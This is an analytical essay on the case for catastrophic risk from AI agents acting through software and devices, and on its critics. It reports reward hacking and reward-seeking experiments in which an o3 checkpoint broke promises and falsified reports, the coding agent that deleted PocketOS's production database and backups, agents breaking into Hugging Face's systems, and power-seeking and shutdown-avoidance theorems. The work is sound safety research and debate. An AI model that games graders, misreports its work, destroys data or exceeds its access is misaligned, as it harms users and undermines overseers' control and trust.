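# AI agents acting against human interests through software and physical devices: the case for catastrophic risk and its critics

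## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take many steps toward a goal with little human direction. People use agents to write and run programs, search the web, buy things online and, in a few experiments, adjust machines. Some researchers argue that agents could pursue goals that conflict with human interests, act on those goals through the programs and devices they can reach, and cause a catastrophe, meaning at least a million deaths or comparable damage. Other researchers think at least one step in this argument fails. People on both sides often leave steps out. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of speakers' conclusions.

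### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when a developer connects it to ordinary software that carries out the actions described in the text. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. The software developer Simon Willison says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

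*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the computer it is running on. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This continues until the model returns a final answer. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

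Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. The agent's closing message may be the least important thing it produces, and a user who reads only that message can miss most of what happened.

Tool access means the programs, accounts, networks and machines that an agent can operate. Permission means what someone has authorised it to do with them, which may be much less. The Codex prompt lists the folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user first. A sandbox (a restricted area of the computer) limits what the agent's commands can do, but it covers only the command tool that Codex supplies, so tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

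A building's heating is a harmless example of how the loop can reach a physical device. Suppose a building manager tells an agent to stop heating the meeting rooms on Fridays because nobody uses them then. The agent calls a tool that reads the room bookings and finds one Friday meeting, in the largest room. It calls another tool that opens the weekly schedule in the building's control program, and it lowers the Friday temperature from 21°C to 15°C for every meeting room except that one. So far, only a few numbers in a program have changed. On Friday morning the control program reads those numbers and signals the radiator valves to close, and the rooms cool. The agent reads the temperature sensors and reports back to the manager.

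Researchers have built most of this chain. *ThermoLLM* (2026) connects a language model to a simulated building with five zones. Every 15 minutes the model proposes heating and cooling settings for the next 75 minutes, and ordinary code checks them before they take effect. The heating setting must be between 12°C and 23.25°C, the cooling setting must be between 23.25°C and 30°C, and the heating setting must be lower than the cooling setting. If the plan fails the check, a fixed rule takes over and the model cannot try again. This check stops absurd numbers, but it would allow a heating setting of 12°C in a full office in January because 12°C is within the permitted range.

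*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) moved from simulation to a real office in Yokohama, with 322 square metres of floor, seven heating and cooling units and an average of 18.6 people at work. A model chose temperature settings based on sensor readings and the workers' own reports of their comfort, which produced measured energy savings of up to 47.92%. However, the system only sent its settings to the occupants, who could apply them at the thermostat. Such experiments are rare. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, of which four had reached the pilot stage and none reported sustained operation. The heating example therefore illustrates a mechanism and is not evidence that agents already run buildings.

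In the argument about agents and devices, "manipulation" means operating or altering programs and machines, as the agent did with the heating schedule. Discussions of AI risk often use the word for deceiving or pressuring people, but persuasion matters to this argument only when it helps an agent operate or alter a program or machine, for instance when the agent talks an employee into opening an account for it.

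### Misuse, malfunction and misaligned goals

An agent that controls an office's heating could leave the office freezing for different reasons. One is misuse. For example, an intruder with a stolen password could tell the agent to turn the heat off, and the agent would comply.

An agent might also malfunction, with no goal behind the error. In a preliminary test for the Yokohama project, Sawada and colleagues gave the model GPT-4 four imaginary room temperatures and a cooling target of 22°C. The model called for more cooling in a room at 19°C than in one at 23°C, and it put the rooms in a consistent order in only about 30% of the trials. It was bad at the task, and nothing in the result suggests that it was trying to make the rooms cold.

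Or the agent might have a misaligned goal, and the argument for catastrophic risk concerns agents that do. A goal here is an outcome that an agent's behaviour reliably steers toward, whether someone assigned it or the agent acquired it in training. It is misaligned if it conflicts with what developers, users or society intend. Suppose training rewarded low energy readings, and the agent came to steer toward them whatever the people in the building needed. It would keep the rooms cold, and if the manager raised the temperature, it would have a reason to lower it again.

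Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why AI agents acting against human interests deserve separate treatment. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown can do terrible but passive damage. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up, whereas a capable agent with a conflicting goal could do both. Safeguards against such an agent have to meet a higher standard, because a barrier that catches random errors may fail against a system that searches for a way around it.

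Researchers classify these risks differently. Bengio and colleagues divide them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (the effects of wide deployment, such as lost jobs), and count loss of control as a malfunction, along with invented facts and faulty code. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only events that kill all or almost all humans. They ask whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. Their question is more useful here because it separates a system that errs from one whose behaviour aims at the harmful result. Some cases are still hard to classify. In task overreach, an agent crosses a limit only to finish the job it was given. A person can also deliberately give an agent a destructive goal, which makes misuse and misalignment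 hard to tell apart.

In *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) says he thinks the emphasis on systems escaping control is a mistake. Many people find a rogue system implausible and conclude that AI poses no existential danger. Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger is the power the technology would give to whoever or whatever used it. If he is right, refuting the argument about misaligned goals would not remove the danger, because people could still misuse the technology.

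### A short history

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully, because almost any goal gives an advanced system reason to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced design "unless explicitly counteracted". His later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, built on Omohundro's work but disliked the word "drive", remarking that people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, not because they have a drive to file them. His orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle,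 on what its final goal could be, so a highly intelligent system would not necessarily have humane values. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same few intermediate goals, such as survival.

For years the debate was about machines that nobody had built. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a halt to the training of advanced AI. That May hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement, published by another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Agents with tools then spread quickly. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. By the end of that year, according to Bengio and colleagues, agents could reliably complete some programming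 tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The models of 2026 can complete much longer tasks. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

### The five premises

For agents that can use tools, the argument runs like this:

1. Some agents will have goals that conflict with human interests.
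2. Such goals will often give the agents reason to gain resources and to keep people from stopping them.
3. The agents will be able to act through programs and devices.
4. People will not stop them in time.
5. The harm could be catastrophic.

Carlsmith's better-known version has six premises and covers the period up to 2070. Its first premises are that people will be able to build capable, planning, strategically aware systems and will have strong incentives to do so, and it ends with the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity. The five-premise version has a weaker conclusion. A reader can accept it and still reject Carlsmith's, because a disaster could kill a million people and leave the survivors fully in charge.

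The argument works only if every premise is true. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, should give the conclusion about 33%. At 50% each, the figure drops to about 3%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they show how two people who differ moderately on every premise can assign very different probabilities to the conclusion. Evidence can also bear directly on some of the premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as claims about whether AI systems pursue goals consistently over long periods, whether they can tell training from deployment, and whether capable, misaligned ones seek power.

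Premise 3 has gained the most support from recent events. Using evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Only months later, the break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can get into real software systems without authorisation, though not that they could keep control of those systems against determined opposition or reach dangerous machinery through them.

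Premise 4 is partly a claim about people, because it predicts a loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes this as a state in which the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs an objection based on human frailty. According to this objection, AI can threaten humanity's existence only if some human failing lets it, and people have good reason to correct those failings anyway, so they need not devote much effort to AI takeover scenarios. The paper calls the final step debatable, and it does look weak. People would still need to know which failings to correct first, and studying the scenarios is one way to find out.

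Critics object most strongly to premises 1 and 2, usually over questions of degree. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that a system would count as misaligned even if it only placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. If premise 1 claims only this much, it is close to trivial. The argument needs agents whose goals are so far off that they would accept enormous harm to people in order to achieve them, and Thorstad finds no existing example of a badly learned goal that comes close to this.

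Thorstad's objection to premise 2 is similar. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So even if resources would be useful to an agent, it does not follow that the agent will do whatever it takes to get them. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that agents would permanently disempower humanity, and a catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths would require less extreme behaviour. Even so, the argument relies largely on the assumption that agents will pursue useful resources despite the harm this causes. Whether real agents would do so depends heavily on what else their training has led them to value.

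## What it means for an agent to have a goal against human interests

Premise 1 holds that some agents will have goals that conflict with human interests. This is hard to test because researchers use "goal" in two senses, and because people's interests conflict with one another. The origin of a goal also affects how it can be corrected. An agent that misreads an instruction may do the same damage as one that learned an unwanted aim in training, but a clearer instruction will fix only the misreading.

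### Two senses of "goal"

In the behavioural sense, an agent's goal is an outcome that its actions reliably steer toward. A single incident is rarely enough to identify such a goal, so researchers test for one by changing the circumstances. Suppose an agent keeps lowering the temperature in an office. When someone locks the heating schedule, the agent finds another way to cool the rooms, and it does much the same in the next building. Low temperatures are then a good candidate for its goal, but so are low energy readings. To tell which it is, the researcher needs a building where cooling the rooms doesn't lower the readings, such as one where the meter does not record the heating. If the agent had instead stopped when the schedule was locked, lowering the temperature might have been only a habit.

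In the internal sense, a goal is something inside the model that represents an outcome and helps cause the actions that lead to it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses the broader notion of a "cognitive pattern", which is any computation within an AI that influences its actions. Evidence for an internal goal is harder to get, because researchers have to find the representation, alter it, and observe the behaviour change to match.

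A little evidence of this kind exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's researchers found that the model's internal activity differed between tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were not. They also found a representation of the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work during training. When they steered the model away from that representation, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So a model can keep track of how its work will be scored and act accordingly. This does not show that the model has a lasting aim, because it could stop acting on that information once training ends.

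### Whose interests

A person's interests are whatever makes their life or affairs go better, which may differ from what they asked for. An agent usually affects the user who gives it a task, the developer who trained it and set its rules, and other people. If a landlord tells an agent to cut heating costs and the agent leaves the tenants cold, it has served the landlord well but harmed the tenants. An agent that refuses to help a user steal a password fails the user but protects the password's owner.

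In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call an AI system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They argue that if a system were much more capable than people, its alignment would make it dangerous, because whoever controlled it could use it to subjugate everyone else. Making agents obedient would therefore protect the people they obey, but possibly nobody else.

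Premise 1 is easy to satisfy in an uninteresting way, because any agent that serves one person in a dispute has a goal that conflicts with someone's interests. The argument for catastrophic risk needs a conflict with interests that nearly everyone shares, such as staying alive. If an outcome kills a million people, it hardly matters whether we judge it by the interests of the user, the developer or society. That choice matters a good deal for smaller incidents, so a report that an agent "acted against humans" is not much use unless it identifies which humans.

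### Where a conflicting goal can come from

An agent can pursue an assigned goal too far. An agent told to reduce a building's energy use might switch off a laboratory freezer full of samples, because the person who set the goal left out a condition that seemed too obvious to mention.

An agent can also set itself a subgoal. If it lacks the access it needs to change the heating schedule, getting that access becomes a temporary goal, and the agent might look for someone else's password, though nobody asked it to. The subgoal normally lapses when the task ends, but the damage may last.

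A goal acquired in training would be more worrying, because the agent would bring it to every task and better instructions might not remove it. Most of the evidence from ordinary use concerns assigned goals and subgoals, but the argument for catastrophe relies mainly on goals acquired in training.

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied harm that nobody involved intends. They tested computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The researchers started from ordinary tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of such agents. For each task, a language model proposed a harm that might occur during the task and a slight rewording of the instruction to make that harm more likely. The agent attempted the reworded task, and an automated judge examined what it had done. The system then revised the wording and tried again,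 under rules that kept the instruction realistic and harmless in intent.

Starting from 361 reworded tasks, the process drew harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in up to 72.5% of the operating system tasks and up to 60.8% of those involving several applications. In one case a user wanted a new account with limited privileges, and the agent weakened the login settings for the whole machine. People checked 117 of the successful rewordings, and these also produced harm when the researchers gave them to other companies' agents.

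These percentages measure how often a persistent search finds a harmless-looking instruction that leads to harmful behaviour, after the researchers had filtered out tasks where harm seemed unlikely. An ordinary user would encounter such behaviour far less often, and Jones and colleagues describe it as rare and hard to catch in normal use. But an agent that carries out millions of tasks will eventually receive many instructions that trigger it.

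Jones and colleagues count a harmful action only if the agent's written reasoning shows that it acted deliberately, which excludes slips such as clicking "delete" instead of "save". They admit that this reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives a model. They attribute the harm to agents misreading users' intentions rather than pursuing aims of their own. The agent that weakened the login settings, for example, apparently thought that this was part of the job. Such behavior is a serious product defect, but it only weakly supports the idea that agents have lasting goals opposed to ours.

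### How training could produce an unwanted goal

Developers train most advanced models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This process can give a model an unwanted goal in two well-known ways.

Reward hacking is scoring highly without solving the task in the intended way (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*). For example, a developer training a model to write programs wants one that puts any list of names in alphabetical order, and the grader checks it on five lists. After many attempts, the model writes a program that contains the five correct answers and does no sorting. The grader gives it full marks, so training makes the model more likely to write programs of that kind. A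 user who supplies a sixth list gets nonsense. The fault is in the score, which rewarded something the developer did not want. Hu and colleagues note that developers of recent leading models report that their models still do this.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the score is correct. Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known video game experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it used that skill to reach the right-hand end, which was not the goal they had intended.

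In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated which goal an agent ends up with in such cases. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features of the training environments strongly influenced how the agents behaved in new ones. This suggests that misgeneralisation follows patterns that researchers could learn to predict. Still, running past a coin is far less serious than tolerating mass death, and Thorstad's complaint that no known example comes close to the required severity applies here.

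### Models that aim at the score

More generally, a model may learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match, whereas a single reward hack may be a narrow trick that works on one kind of test. Reward-seeking is also hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one do the same things as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

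Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and training manuals, and trained two copies of the model on different versions. In one version, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. In the other, these preferences were swapped. Neither style is better, so if both copies used the style their grader supposedly preferred, that was evidence of reward-seeking.

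The researchers had first tried describing only one party's preference. This failed because the models inferred that the other parties would want the same thing, and a model that uses double quotation marks to please its users is not reward-seeking. The researchers also did not want to state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and choose the answer that made it look good.

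Their measure compares the two copies. If R is the share of attempts that contain a given feature, the gap is:

Δ = logit R(grader wants it, other party does not) − logit R(grader does not, other party does)

Here logit R means ln(R / (1 − R)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the party each version was trained to please. However, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already leaned toward the grader. Still, the result is a reason to trust changes in the measure more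 than its absolute level.

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to favor the grader grew between the earliest checkpoint and the latest, whether the alternative was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Results changed much less in comparisons without the grader. The tendency clearly grew on short programming exercises, but results were mixed on more realistic ones.

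Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. When the documents stated that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%. The odds of a broken promise were therefore about twice as high with the first set of documents as with the second early in training, and nearly 70 times as high late in training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

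The 87% can't be attributed mainly to the documents, because the late checkpoint broke its promises about that often before it saw any of them. Telling it that the grader rewarded finished tasks barely changed its behaviour, but telling it that the grader rewarded honesty changed it much more. The late checkpoint could keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the scoring.

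This is good evidence that training can give a model a goal, in the behavioural sense, that its developers did not intend. However, it comes mainly from coding tasks, on an unfinished model without safety training, and may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results may be right. If they are, it would be useful to know when reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking and when it does not.

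Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. Arguments about how traits spread have been mostly qualitative, and measurements would let researchers test them. If developers knew which pressures favour misaligned traits, they could try to remove those pressures.

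An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to predict that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps with almost every task, unlike a trick for sorting names. In the model, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about the reward or relies on skills specific to that task, and practice in one environment carries over to similar ones. If reasoning about the reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, it can become dominant even when it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more varied the training has to be. *Physics of RL* describes some of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly never helps a model that is also reasoning about the reward.

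The obvious fix for the agent that ran past the coin is more varied training, with the coin in different places. If the prediction holds, that training could also make reward-seeking more likely.

A reward-seeking model doesn't necessarily aim to hurt anyone, and it may behave faultlessly under a good grader. Højmark and colleagues worry about how it behaves without one. If the grader is flawed, the model will aim for work that looks correct over work that is correct. If there is no grader, nothing in particular ties its behaviour to what its developers intended. In the extreme case, it might try to take over the scoring process itself, and its pursuit of a high score could then start to threaten people.

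### The PocketOS deletion

In late April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live database its customers depend on. PocketOS is a start-up that makes software car-rental firms use to run their reservations and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, gives a timeline of the 30 hours of disruption that followed.

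According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it had a problem with its credentials. It deleted a storage volume at Railway, the start-up's cloud provider, to solve the problem, without stopping to ask. The deletion took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that Railway's system allowed the same command to wipe the backups.

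The assigned goal here was harmless. The agent set itself the subgoal of getting past the credential problem, and the deletion was a means to that. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent was trying to destroy the data, and the loss did not help with the job.

This was task overreach if the agent's reasoning identified live data on the volume and it went ahead anyway, crossing a limit in order to finish the task. If it took the volume for part of the test system, it made a factual mistake with very damaging results. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, which suggests a mistake. The agent's later "confession" to guessing and skipping verification, which Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, also suggests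 a mistake.

The confession is weak evidence, however. Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* that the part of a current AI that talks and apologises does not seem to control the part that writes code. He compares it to an ambassador who sincerely promises peace while his government prepares to invade. He bases his argument largely on his own experience with the models. A simpler reason for caution is that a model asked to explain a disaster can read the record of what happened and write a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches what produced the original command.

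The deletion may also have resulted partly from a tendency the agent learned in training, since rewarding finished tasks could well teach agents to continue when they should ask. One deletion at one company isn't enough to establish this, so researchers would have to put the same agent in many similar situations and measure how often it continued without asking.

### The objection that AI has no goals

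Computing's headline described the agent as going "rogue", as did Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Critics dislike the word because it suggests that the machine rebelled, when the story is about people's decisions. The criticism has some merit in the PocketOS case because, as Jacobs notes, the agent had production-level access to Railway's infrastructure for a job that belonged in a test system. Crane also blamed Cursor, Railway and an industry that, in his view, sells safety faster than it delivers it.

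People have had the same argument about the more alarming incidents of 2026. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) describes two readings of the cases in which models under test hacked outside systems. Either the companies' security was slapdash, or the models were about to escape their makers' control. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* that the models that attacked Hugging Face had not developed a political agenda, and that OpenAI had relaxed the models' usual restrictions for the test. Some critics go further and argue that a language model has no goals at all and only produces likely text. Specialists still disagree about this, and the experts in a Delphi survey, which questions a panel over several rounds, also disagreed about AI goals.

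The usual reply to the claim that an AI's "goal" is only a metaphor is that harm requires only goal-like behaviour. A chess program presumably wants nothing, but it will still take your queen if you leave it undefended. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that one can speak of goals even in current systems. For those who doubt this, they suggest defining the systems at issue as autonomous and goal-directed, and point out that companies have strong incentives to build them. This seems to me a decisive answer to the metaphor objection.

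Explaining an agent's behavior by its goals is compatible with holding people responsible for that behavior, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite even though the trainer still has to find out why the dog bit.

A subtler form of the objection is that an agent may behave as if it had a goal without having one. On this view, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever actions worked in a given situation, which produces a bundle of habits triggered by different contexts, with no single aim. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that such training can still produce a system that plans, because planning is a flexible way to solve many different tasks. They add that even habits survive training because they are useful, so some could be dangerous.

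That answer establishes a possibility but gives little indication of how likely it is. A bundle of habits could wreck a database in nine seconds, but a catastrophe would probably take many steps, in unfamiliar circumstances and against people trying to prevent it. Habits that depend on context might not persist throughout. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, which may be absent on another. No experiment described here has found an agent that keeps pursuing one harmful aim across very different tasks while people try to correct it.

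## Why different goals could lead agents to seek resources and power

Nobody can say in advance what goals a future agent will acquire in training, but Premise 2 offers a way to predict part of its behaviour. If money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, then agents with very different goals may all seek them. Resistance to being switched off would be a special case of this general tendency to seek resources and power.

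### The thesis in its original form

Omohundro argued that a system pursuing a goal does better if it understands and improves its own workings. To improve itself while keeping the same goal, it needs to state that goal precisely. It will therefore tend to represent the goal as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number based on how much the system values it. It will then try to act like the rational agent of economics, which picks the action with the highest expected utility (the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is). Omohundro derived his drives from this argument, including the drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. He allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own utility functions.

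Bostrom's 2012 paper gave the argument its standard form. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many different situations, so these things are "likely to be pursued by a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The thesis covers a wide range of goals but not all of them, so it allows for exceptions such as an agent whose only goal is to delete itself, which has no use for survival.

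One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than people, whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The decimals never end, so it could always use more computers to calculate more of them. Bostrom thought that such an agent would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats to itself. It might cooperate with people while that helped the calculation, but its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity.

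### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

Bostrom argues that because something would be useful to agents, they will probably pursue it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that this does not follow. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. Whether it makes sense to pursue something depends on what the agent would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives, as well as on how useful it would be.

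The argument for catastrophe must also show that an agent would harm people to get resources. An agent can pursue resources without hurting anyone, just as Thorstad would like more money but would not rob a bank for it.

Omohundro and Bostrom make a good case that resources are useful, and few critics dispute this for money or energy. The claim is trickier for "power". Gallow points out that if power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition. But we can't infer from that definition what a powerful agent would do, or whether its power would leave people worse off.

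### What Turner and colleagues proved

Some critics think the worry about power-seeking comes from imagining machines as people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to derive the tendency from the structure of an agent's environment, without assuming human-like instincts.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states and actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects at least as much reward as any other. A discount rate γ, from 0 to 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. When γ is 1, an optimal policy maximizes the agent's average reward in the long run.

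The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent cannot influence it. E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has high power if an agent starting there could do well under many different reward functions.

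There are infinitely many reward functions, so a claim about "most" of them needs a way to count them. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward. The set of all shuffled versions is called its orbit. One option beats another "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is the better option under at least as many versions as the other is. They apply the same method to probability distributions over reward functions.

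The theorem also needs a symmetry in the environment. Suppose an agent can end up in one of two sets of long-run outcomes, and that swapping some states for others turns every outcome in the smaller set into an outcome in the larger one, so the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. If neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes, then for most reward functions an agent that maximises its average reward will tend to end up in the larger set. The proof applies the same swap to the rewards. Whenever a reward function makes the smaller set strictly better, the swapped function makes the larger set strictly better, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as the smaller.

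Such agents therefore tend not to end up in any one particular state where they could stay forever. Researchers often model shutdown as a state of this kind that the agent cannot leave, so an optimal agent avoids it for most reward functions. In the paper's example, the video game Pac-Man, the game stops on one final screen if a ghost catches the player, but a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is thus optimal for most ways of assigning rewards, including ones very different from the game's usual score.

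### A case with four end states

A small example illustrates the theorem and its limits. An agent must go left or right. Going left leads to a single end state, A, while going right lets the agent choose among three others, B, C and D. The agent stays in its end state forever and cares only about which one it reaches. Swapping A with B turns the left branch into part of the right one, so the theorem's symmetry condition holds.

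Suppose the values of the four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to be the best. Three of the states are on the right, so an optimal agent goes right with probability 3/4. Shuffling four different values among the states gives the same result, because A, the only state on the left, gets the highest value in six of the 24 possible assignments.

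The right branch also offers more power. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that goes left can expect a value of 1/2, while one that goes right can take the best of three, which averages 3/4.

Suppose instead that A is the best state in 60% of draws, perhaps because the developers were trying to train an agent that wanted A and usually succeeded. The agent then goes left 60% of the time, and the conclusion reverses. The branches and the agent's rationality are the same, but its goals are drawn from a different probability distribution.

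The theorem is still true in this second case. If B, C and D share the remaining 40% equally, each is best in about 13% of draws. Shuffling produces four versions of the distribution, depending on which state has the 60%. In three of the four, the best state is on the right about 87% of the time, so most versions still favour going right. However, the developers trained their agent under the version that favours going left. The theorem counts each version equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice.

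The paper also acknowledges that real agents rarely see the whole state of their environment and that trained agents are rarely optimal. It includes an environment in which one action leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice for only a third of reward functions, because for the others it is a detour. So even in the theory, acting optimally doesn't always mean seeking power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes the assumption of optimality by extending results about power to policies within a small margin, ε, of optimal.

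These results strongly support the claim that having more options is useful. They also support the claim that agents will seek more options, but only if the agents are close to optimal and their goals are spread fairly evenly over the possibilities. They do not support the claim that this would catastrophically harm people, because the model includes no one besides the agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers anyone.

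### Gallow's agent with random desires

Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia and assuming that we know nothing about what she wants. Each way the world could turn out has a number for how well it satisfies her. He assumes that we expect the same number for every world, that the true number is as likely to be above that figure as below it by any given amount, and that learning the number for one world gives us no information about the others. Unlike the agents in the four-state example, Sia may also care about what she does, not only about where she ends up. For example, she might prefer not to interrupt her calculation of pi to conquer anything.

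Gallow proves that when Sia makes a one-off choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either one, no matter how many resources one of them would bring her.

The result is consistent with the figure of 3/4. Suppose an agent that went right were given B, C or D at random. It would have to compare the value of A with the average value of the other three, and if the values are uniformly distributed, A is above that average half the time. The larger branch has an advantage only because the agent can choose among its outcomes later.

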